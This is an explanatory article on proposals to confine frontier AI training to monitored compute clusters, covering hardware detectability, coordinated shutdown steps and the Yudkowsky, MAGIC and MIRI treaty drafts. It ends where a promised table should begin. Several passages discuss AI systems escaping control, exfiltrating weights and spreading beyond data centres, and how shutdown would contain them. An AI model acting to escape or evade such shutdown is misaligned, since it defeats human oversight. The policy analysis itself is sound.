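# Restricting frontier AI training to a few monitored compute clusters: how it would work, whom it would bind and whether it is feasible

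## Why a few large clusters could be watched and shut down

Restricting frontier AI training to monitored clusters is a proposed form of arms control. Governments would agree to let companies and state laboratories train the most capable AI models only at a few sites, and each state would report its sites' locations and hardware to a monitoring body. Inspectors could then track how much computing each site does, and governments could shut down all the sites together if they came to think the work too dangerous. No such agreement is in force. The proposal draws on the treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons, and it depends on the machines used to train a leading model being so big and so hard to make that a state would struggle to hide or replace them.

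*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives four reasons why governments might want such a power. AI systems could escape human control, malicious users could turn them to bioweapons or cyberattacks, a race between states could end in war, and whoever controls the strongest systems could entrench an authoritarian government. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants a halt, so they have a stake in whether one is judged practicable.

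### How large a training run is

An AI model of the current kind is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Chips connected so they can work on one job form a cluster. After the run, anyone who has the file of weights can use the model, which engineers call inference.

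The usual measure of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model's prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

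Training time is the total number of operations divided by the speed of the hardware, in operations per second (FLOP/s). The common unit of speed is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Assuming that chips in a big run reach 40 per cent of their rated speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data, a single H100 would need some 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, and 20,000 of them would need about 55 days. Frontier training therefore happens in industrial buildings, which is why people consider inspecting it.

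### Four properties of the hardware

Building a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute (computing hardware and the work it does). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the input governments can most realistically control. Compute is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. The paper compares it to uranium. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, makes nearly the same case. The figures behind the 2024 argument are now out of date, and some of the newer ones strengthen it while others weaken it.

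The largest clusters have become easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues considered clusters drawing dozens of megawatts and estimated that 20,000 H100s would need a little over 25. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site in November 2026, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch, a research organisation, finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, and often infers their power from the visible cooling equipment. It expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site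 in Inner Mongolia with some 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. An intelligence service can presumably do the same.

A state could build a cluster inside a mountain, but it would still have to supply it with power. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips about twenty. The page describes its numbers as first-draft guesses.

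Coverage of smaller sites is much worse. Epoch AI includes a site only if it will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete (the bar is lower outside the United States), and says that smaller ones are harder to find. The 20,000 H100s that could repeat the Llama 3.1 run in two months need about a quarter of that power. Epoch also estimates that its dataset covers only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of March 2026 against 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold through 2025. Most of the chips are therefore outside the few largest clusters. To put all significant hardware in a few places, a regime would have to move a great deal of it, a step known as consolidation.

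Excludability is the most obvious of the four properties. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Nobody has that power over a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. In 2026 AI laboratories are often tenants in data centres that other companies own and control. Amazon, for example, owns the New Carlisle site and Oracle owns the Abilene site. A government that wants to stop a training run can therefore send the order to the owner as well as the developer. This is less useful when the owner is abroad. G42, an Emirati company, owns the site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid checks that depend on where the chips are by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

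An inspector can count a site's chips and calculate a ceiling on how much computation the site can have done. A hundred thousand H100s running for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision, nearly seven times the Llama run, whatever program they run. The ceiling doubles at 8-bit precision because the chips' rated speed doubles, so a treaty would have to specify the precision. An inspector can't tell from the ceiling what the operations were for. It is also only a rough guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is a "high-level proxy" for what a model can do, and that any threshold would have to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

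Under a fixed limit on training compute, bigger sites are easier to find but leave less time to catch a violation. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and New Carlisle stood at about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. If all of that capacity worked as one cluster, which Epoch cautions is not always the case, it could repeat the Llama run in under two days. A monthly inspection would have been enough to catch a 55-day run, but could miss one that short.

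The case made in 2024 was strongest on the supply chain, and that part has mostly held. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor to supply data fast enough, and TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) still counts three major suppliers, with SK hynix ahead of Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats that memory, the advanced logic wafers and the packaging that joins the two as the industry's bottlenecks. There are few customers as well. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 per cent of the memory and of the leading type of packaging in 2025, by value.

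This is most likely to change in China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly 3 times to 9. Together, these estimates put Huawei's output of computing power at about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's in 2026 and a hundredth in 2028. That share is still very small, but it would come from a supply chain that the United States and its allies do not control, so an agreement that relied on chokepoints would eventually need China's consent. Chokepoints also restrict only future chip production, not the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold.

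### How a coordinated shutdown would go

No group of states has ever switched off its AI clusters together. Existing research covers only parts of how to do so, but those parts fit together into a sequence.

To shut down a cluster within its own borders, a government could order the laboratory, the site's owner or the electricity utility to act. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt running AI systems, lists six points at which someone could intervene, including the power supply, and who controls each. The study found no legal instrument that provides for a halt at several of those points at once, and none that names the servers, the chips beneath them or the power supply. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did specify what a full shutdown would have required the developer to halt: training, the model itself and any versions derived from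 it that the developer still controlled. A shutdown across several countries would need a joint order. No government can command another's utilities, and none will want to go first, so each would direct the operators in its own territory to shut down at an agreed time.

The operators then end the jobs. The software that schedules work on a cluster can stop a training run quickly. Little progress is lost, because long runs save copies of the weights at intervals in case of faults, and the same developer can later resume the run from a saved copy.

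Next, engineers cut the site's outside network connections, so that no person or program can send the weights elsewhere, and then cut both the main and backup power. The order of these steps is a matter of judgement. *The Law of Stop* notes that a power cut may corrupt logs that investigators would want afterwards, which is a reason to end the jobs in an orderly way first. If operators suspect that a system is already copying itself out, they may prefer to skip that step and risk losing the logs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with that kind of emergency, counts networks and power among five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system needs to operate worldwide. It sets containment as the aim, so the system may survive on a disk provided it can no longer act freely.

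Model weights stored on disk survive a power cut, so the operator must still lock the storage, account for every copy and decide who keeps the keys. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of model weight security as "medium", meaning it still needs significant effort before it works in practice.

Finally, the rivals want proof. A full shutdown is much easier to prove than any milder measure, because a data centre without electricity is not training anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that outsiders could confirm this from the site's power draw together with knowledge of its generators, or possibly from thermal images. If the operator unplugs only the AI chips and leaves the rest of the building running, cameras or inspectors would have to check, unless the chips' power and cooling demands are distinctive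 enough for outside measurements to suffice. It is far harder to prove that chips left running are doing something harmless. The UN board reports that experts disagree completely about whether rival states could rely on mechanisms inside the hardware for this kind of proof. Optimists say it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists say it cannot be done.

Each of these steps is easier with fewer sites. With ten, there are only ten owners to telephone, and a rival can keep inspectors at every site. With several thousand server rooms, some will stop late or mistakenly not stop at all, and nobody can tell those mistakes from cheating. Shutdown is also easier if the sites do nothing but AI. Most data centres host other work, and Scher and Thiergart advise against mixing the two because cutting power to a whole building would take down whatever else depends on it.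 Even an AI-only site has customers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that 90 per cent of its workload was inference. The estimate is several years old, but if the share is anywhere near that, shutting down a site that does both training and inference would cut off far more ordinary use than training. Shutting down a training-only site would disrupt less, so the threat to do it would be a little more believable.

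Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade of readiness to periodic inspections, continuous monitoring and controls at the level of the data centre. They grade consolidation into declared sites "medium" and control through special hardware in the chips "low". They call these grades preliminary, and the grades cover only the technology, not whether a state would agree to its use. Concentrating compute in a few places and recording where they are also creates a risk, because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, such a register would itself attract spies.

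### What a shutdown leaves running

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, and developers can often compress a model to run on fewer. Shutting down the declared clusters would therefore stop new training, but people could still run copies that had been stolen or released. For example, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, and no order to Meta or to a cluster owner can recall them.

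How hard it is to shut down a dangerous AI system depends on where its copies are running. Barnett and colleagues think it would be fairly straightforward, technically, if the system ran only in data centres, but they do not know whether it would be possible if the system had spread to personal computers. The measures they name for further study are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. A government that used these measures would do enormous damage to its own country and might still fail to shut the system down.

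Switching off every copy of a model would not stop some kinds of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that switching off works if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can get at, and interrupt it without causing something worse. A training run at a declared cluster meets the first two conditions about as well as anything could, but a model's output does not once other people have acted on it. If someone has used a model to design a pathogen and passed the design on, cutting the model's power will not stop others from using the design. Sastry and colleagues use the same example to argue that rules on the use of AI cannot be enough and that governments must also act while a model is in development.

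That argument holds as long as training needs a conspicuous amount of hardware. The If Anyone Builds It page is optimistic on the condition that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, and it predicts that better algorithms will lower that number. Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, would also weaken the link between a dangerous model and a large building.

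### Symmetry and exemption

The discussion so far covers whether governments could watch and stop large clusters. Whose clusters those would be is a separate question, which depends on whether the rules apply equally to all parties and who is exempt.

Symmetry is the extent to which the same limits, inspections and penalties apply to every state, including the most powerful. The American export controls of October 2022 had very little of it. They banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, but set no matching limit on what American companies could buy. An exemption frees a named actor, activity, model or size of cluster from a limit that binds others. The controls exempted consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, because the government did not want to disrupt ordinary trade. Sastry and colleagues warned that these chips were becoming powerful enough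 to serve the purposes the controls were meant to block.

A treaty might treat all states alike and still let each keep small clusters unmonitored, as a 2025 draft agreement does for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Or it might forbid large training runs everywhere except at one international laboratory, in which case it would matter a good deal which country hosted the laboratory. For a coordinated shutdown, the exemptions matter at least as much as the rule. If an agreement exempted military clusters, inspectors could confirm that every declared site had shut down, and each side would know that the other's companies had stopped but not whether the other's military had.

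## Two proposals of 2023: a ceiling with no exceptions and a ceiling with one exempt laboratory

The two best-known early proposals for a worldwide limit on training compute both covered military clusters, but they differed over whether anyone could exceed the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in TIME on 29 March 2023 that nobody should be allowed to. Later that year Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, and several co-authors proposed a similar limit that one international laboratory could exceed.

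### Nobody above the ceiling

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He did not sign it, because he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs (the graphics processors on which developers train AI models) and stop all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely. They would set a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train a system, lower it over the years, and track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to be willing to launch an airstrike on a cluster if a country outside the agreement built one.

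The ceiling has to fall because algorithms improve. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A ceiling that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would then have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after five years just to keep capability from rising.

Yudkowsky refused exceptions because he thinks that if anyone builds a superhumanly capable AI with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. His article describes such AI as a technology with "no true owner". In his view, nobody would control it, so it makes no difference who builds it, and a system trained by an American military laboratory would kill Americans along with everybody else. The usual reasons for a military exemption are that a state's own forces will be responsible or that they need the weapon to deter an enemy. Both assume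 that somebody can use the system.

He would not trust a careful builder either, arguing that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He thinks engineers could not learn from a serious failure, as they usually do, because the first one would leave nobody alive. He suggests that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more.

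The article also makes a diplomatic argument that depends less on certainty about extinction. If the United States began the ban, China would need to see that the Americans were not using it to get ahead, and an exemption for the American military would be good evidence that they were.

The argument from control gets weaker as the danger gets less certain. Suppose a state puts the probability of losing control at *p* and the cost to itself at *C*, and expects to gain *V* if it builds the system first and keeps control. Compared with a world in which nobody builds, building pays if

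(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *C*

If *p* is close to 1, the size of the prize hardly matters. At 10 per cent, the state should hold back only if it thinks the loss would be more than nine times as large as the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a fuller model and reaches a similar result: a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the other parameters. A government that believes the risk is 10 per cent might therefore want a ban for everyone else and an exemption for itself. But *C* includes only that government's own losses. Other states would run the same risk without a share of the prize, so they have reason to refuse the exemption even if they think Yudkowsky greatly overestimates the danger.

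Yudkowsky did consider one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts to talk or plan. The exception fits the rest of his argument because it would cover a kind of system he thinks fairly harmless, whoever built it. He added that he would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he keeps the universal rule, but governments would collect the chips for training and running large models in a limited number of data centres, which could operate only under international supervision. His 2023 article proposed closing such data centres. He argues that exempting even one country would defeat the purpose. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, developers could go on improving AI there until they produced something that killed people everywhere.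 He adds that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, because the remaining researchers would reach the same result slightly later.

That is a demanding standard for a treaty, and two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think anyone would adopt the policy. The article also does not name an inspectorate or describe a procedure for ending the ban.

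### A treaty with a number in it

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that sets out some of the mechanisms for a cap. Its fourteen articles borrow from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits the draft to Miotti and Akash Wasil, but the current version lists only Miotti.

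The draft requires each state to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers and users must show that they are following safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A separate clause bans human-level AI, which the draft equates with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and artificial superintelligence, however little compute they use.

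These thresholds are low. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, one H100 performs 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. Most AI projects may still fall below that, but a regulator would have to monitor anyone able to rent one good chip for a month. A thousand H100s would reach the upper threshold in the same time. They would draw perhaps 1.3 megawatts, based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate for a larger cluster. That is far too little to make a building stand out in satellite images, so enforcement would depend on knowing where the chips are.

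The draft's ban on possession also makes no exception for models that already exist. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, was trained with about 38 times as much compute as the upper threshold, so a state that joined today would have to outlaw copies that an unknown number of its citizens already have.

The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training arithmetic at 16 or 8 bits. A government could therefore leave most of a training run uncounted by reading the definition literally.

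To enforce the ceiling, states would report the quantity and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, under a procedure that lets others verify the reports and detect secret sites. States would also develop and regularly test plans for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use, set up a hotline between leaders, protect whistleblowers, and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, because Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time.

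Much of the draft leaves terms to be agreed later. States would undertake to negotiate "in good faith" over access for independent evaluators and over an international agency to verify compliance. The draft specifies no penalties. It would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two countries with no large clusters could bring it into effect. Any party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The same rules would apply to every party, but they would not bind the United States or China unless those countries joined.

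### Where the exemption is

The treaty draft contains no exemption from the cap, but a companion policy paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), would prohibit development above the cap "except within MAGIC", a Multinational AGI Consortium. The version dated September 2025 still contains that phrase.

The treaty and the paper are not fully consistent. Under Article VI of the treaty, the future agency would do research on very powerful AI systems and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. But no article allows the agency to train above the cap in the meantime, and the party hosting it would have promised to prohibit such training. Negotiators would have to add an exemption, or the agency would have to prove that it could build these systems safely without training any above the cap.

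Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that one laboratory be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. It would be a guarded facility with computers cut off from the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing what they learned. They suggest that a neutral country host it, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Member states would order cloud companies to block large runs, check one another's enforcement, and refuse AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

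MAGIC would start at the level of the best existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. Its researchers would try to match those models' abilities using designs they could understand and keep within known bounds. If they could prove the result safe, they would go on to slightly more capable systems; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models. Miotti proposes regular drills, such as withdrawing ChatGPT for a few minutes to see how long it takes. This seems sensible, since a drill would expose a wrong telephone number or a reluctant operator before an emergency. But the laboratory doing the most dangerous training would control the system for halting everyone else's, and the proposals describe no separate system for halting MAGIC's own.

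The idea reappears in *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan from ControlAI, the campaign group to which Miotti now belongs. The plan has three phases. Countries first pass laws and set up institutions that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They then build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and only then turn to powerful AI under human control. The plan's international laboratory, GUARD, is a successor to MAGIC. If "anyone" includes GUARD, its exemption is narrower than MAGIC's, because it could exceed the limits on companies but could not build superintelligence during those 20 years. One reader suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make it more acceptable to the industry. That would give it customers and investors who wanted faster progress, much like those of the companies it is supposed to replace.

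### What the laboratory would gain and what it would risk

The exemption gives states something in return for stopping. Under Yudkowsky's ban, they would give up any benefits of advanced AI, perhaps for decades. Hausenloy and colleagues would share MAGIC's discoveries with all members, starting with scientific results like those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Countries that could not win an AI race would get a share of the results and some influence over the work. These early benefits are a weak argument for an exemption, though, because Hausenloy and colleagues expect specialised systems to remain legal outside MAGIC, so a member could have many such results without any laboratory above the cap. Only the later benefits, from the general-purpose systems that people worry about, would require the exempt laboratory.

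The stronger case concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that researchers need to test their ideas on the newest models and correct what goes wrong, and that a ban would confine them to old ones. She cites the years before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and produced theories that, in her view, have mostly aged badly. The comparison is imperfect because researchers under a ban would still have the existing models, though they would lose many of those too under Miotti's treaty draft. But if Belrose is even partly right, letting one laboratory keep building and testing models has a real advantage over a complete stop.

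Yudkowsky's objection also applies to MAGIC, because if nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, its international staff do not know either. MAGIC would have no competitors and so no need to hurry, which would remove one cause of recklessness. It could stop when it saw evidence of danger, but it would have to recognise that evidence. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe, so MAGIC's stopping rule depends on a proof that does not yet exist. An honest laboratory might therefore stay at the level where it began, which would leave little point in the exemption, while one under pressure to produce results might accept a weaker proof.

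A leak of MAGIC's research could do harm even if MAGIC never lost control of anything. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that its researchers might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and that people outside could apply those methods to the largest models to make them far more capable. These methods would also weaken the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting MAGIC's research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

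That secrecy creates a political problem, because every member would give up advanced AI but only a few people would see the work done in its place. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that inclusion may conflict with security, and propose broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They do not say how members would vote, who would appoint the director or what a member could do if it thought another had placed spies on the staff. A government that distrusted these arrangements would have a motive to keep a secret programme as insurance.

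Members would also fight over when to raise the cap. Under the treaty draft, the agency adjusts the thresholds and judges the evidence, so whoever controls the agency also controls when the moratorium ends. Belrose expects intense, possibly violent conflict among participating countries over that decision. A state that was ahead in chips would presumably accept the evidence of safety sooner than one that was behind.

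A single successful laboratory would hold enormous power. MAGIC's proposers expect its later systems to automate a large fraction of the work that people now do. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025) argues that the few people in charge of such systems would pose a catastrophic risk, in addition to the risk that the systems escape control. A treaty might reduce that danger by spreading authority among many governments, or increase it by eliminating the laboratory's competitors. Belrose argues that the global institutions needed to enforce any pause would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely, even without an exempt laboratory. Yudkowsky's ban would need much the same inspectors and police powers, but it would not give anyone a monopoly on the technology.

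Splitting up the laboratory would help with some of this. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would allow more approaches to safety but be somewhat less secure. The exemption could also go to an alliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a joint project, led by the United States with allied governments and companies, to conduct frontier training runs. Allies would probably find it easier to agree on access and staffing than the United States and China would. But China would then face a limit that its main rival could exceed, and Yudkowsky thought this kind of advantage-seeking would stop China from joining.

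### Chips and algorithms that pile up

Belrose also argues that a ban would cause problems when it ended. Most 2023 proposals for a pause restricted training but not chip development. She notes that the computing power a given sum would buy in GPUs doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. This unused capability is called a hardware overhang, and algorithms that researchers discover during the pause would add to it.

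Belrose considers this the main danger. She thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because people can use one generation of systems to study and check the next only if the next is not much stronger. She expects fairly gradual progress without a pause, so she thinks the ban would cause the jump its supporters fear.

Governments could instead raise the ceiling in stages, but this would only partly help. If they phased out a ten-year ban over five years, developers would absorb fifteen years of hardware improvement in those five years, which is six doublings instead of the usual two. Belrose also doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling widens the gap further, because the largest legal run shrinks while the hardware for an illegal one gets cheaper.

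*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats the shortage of AI chips as strong evidence that a pause would not end in a sharp jump to superintelligence. If developers are already buying every chip they can get, there is no idle stock, and hardware would still be a bottleneck when the pause ended. The shortage has lasted. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky observes that customers want more training chips than Nvidia has to sell. But a shortage today doesn't show what would happen after a ten-year ban on training alone. Companies would keep buying chips for inference and could switch many of them to training once it was legal.

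AI Impacts, a research group, looked for similar overhangs in the history of other technologies and concluded that there were none. A reader raised a good objection. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so little accumulates when that research stops. In AI the bottleneck may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. If so, the lack of overhangs in other technologies is weak evidence that there would be none in AI.

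A more direct answer is to control the hardware as well. Belrose argues against what she considers a realistic pause, in which some countries stop training while chips keep improving everywhere. Yudkowsky would close the large clusters and track GPU sales, and Hausenloy and colleagues would monitor the supply chain. But tracking chips does not prevent manufacturers from making better ones. To stop computing power from accumulating, governments would also have to limit chip production or research, which Belrose considers politically much harder because the same processors have many other uses.

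Whether the overhang is a decisive objection depends on what people would do with the time. If ten years of safety research produced a reliable method of control, a rapid catch-up might be acceptable. If the research stagnated, as Belrose expects, the world would face the jump knowing little more than before. Yudkowsky's ban has no planned end, so for him the overhang matters mainly if the ban collapses, which is a real risk for a ban meant to last thirty years. An exempt laboratory could adopt better hardware gradually and study each step. It would also accumulate algorithms that nobody outside had seen, and anyone who stole them late in the moratorium could run them on much cheaper chips than existed when the moratorium began.

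## The 2025 draft agreement: training caps, chip consolidation and monitoring

The most detailed proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It consists of fifteen draft articles and a commentary. It keeps Yudkowsky's rule that nobody may exceed the ceiling, and adds the numbers and procedures that his article lacked. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models. The draft has no equivalent of MAGIC, and lists a globally monitored AI project only among the conditions that states might want to meet before they lift the restrictions.

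The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### The limits on training

Article II defines the terms and Article IV sets the rules. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which is further training of a model after its initial training, for example to improve its reasoning. Any new training of a model older than the agreement would count as post-training.

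To get approval, a developer would hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the FLOP it needs. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would then have to agree in writing. During the run, the coalition's technical body could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

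The draft defines an operation more carefully than Miotti's treaty does. It counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't fit more operations under a limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. But each limit applies to a single run, and Articles II and IV don't specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they aren't, a developer could exceed the post-training limit over several runs, each too small to need approval.

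Existing models are exempt from the main cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those developers had published the weights. Unlike Miotti's treaty, the MIRI draft allows people to keep running these models, and it limits post-training to stop anyone from improving them much. The technical body could also exempt particular activities, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and some of the exempt training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to read the code to tell such a run from a forbidden one.

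MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the thresholds are so low. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but developers find that out only after training it, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate FLOP before they start. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so MIRI set the cap somewhat below the compute used to train models that it considers not yet dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

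MIRI acknowledges that the draft agreement is a gamble. The agreement would fail if someone could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using methods that predate it. It would also fail if secret research made 10²² FLOP enough, because nobody has to declare a run that small.

### Where the chips would go

Article V would give each state 120 days from the agreement taking effect to locate every cluster on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility under monitoring. A 2026 revision also limits an undeclared cluster's total memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or share work over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 chips and is well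 over the limit.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a state still had too many sites for inspectors to cover, the technical body could require the state to consolidate them further.

States would submit a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not write off working chips as scrap.

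The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think states could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but they concede that the receiving sites may need more capacity before they can take the chips from other sites. They suggest states might instead consolidate sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could manage this schedule more easily, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

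Article VI extends the monitoring to new chips, from the manufacture of memory and processors through packaging and sale to installation in a declared cluster. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Transfers of manufacturing equipment, even between members, would need the unanimous consent of the governing council. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer, and Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The council could also limit annual chip production, which would slow the accumulation of hardware that Belrose fears would follow a ban on training alone.

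Article VII would require continuous monitoring of declared clusters. If inspectors could not establish that a cluster's chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the owner, who would lose revenue from idle chips if the verification method was untested.

Military and intelligence clusters fall under the same limits, even if their work has nothing to do with AI. At sensitive sites, however, inspectors could rely more on automated checks and have less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members may consider this unfair. The concession is much narrower than a military exemption, provided the automated checks work. If they fail, the rule on unverifiable chips would require a state to switch off its own military's computers, and it is hard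 to imagine any major power complying.

### How quickly a cluster could break the rules

The training caps and the limit on cluster size are connected by a simple calculation. If the chips run at half their rated 16-bit speed,

time = FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5)

The table gives results for four cluster sizes. The last column is about the size of the largest training runs in late 2025.

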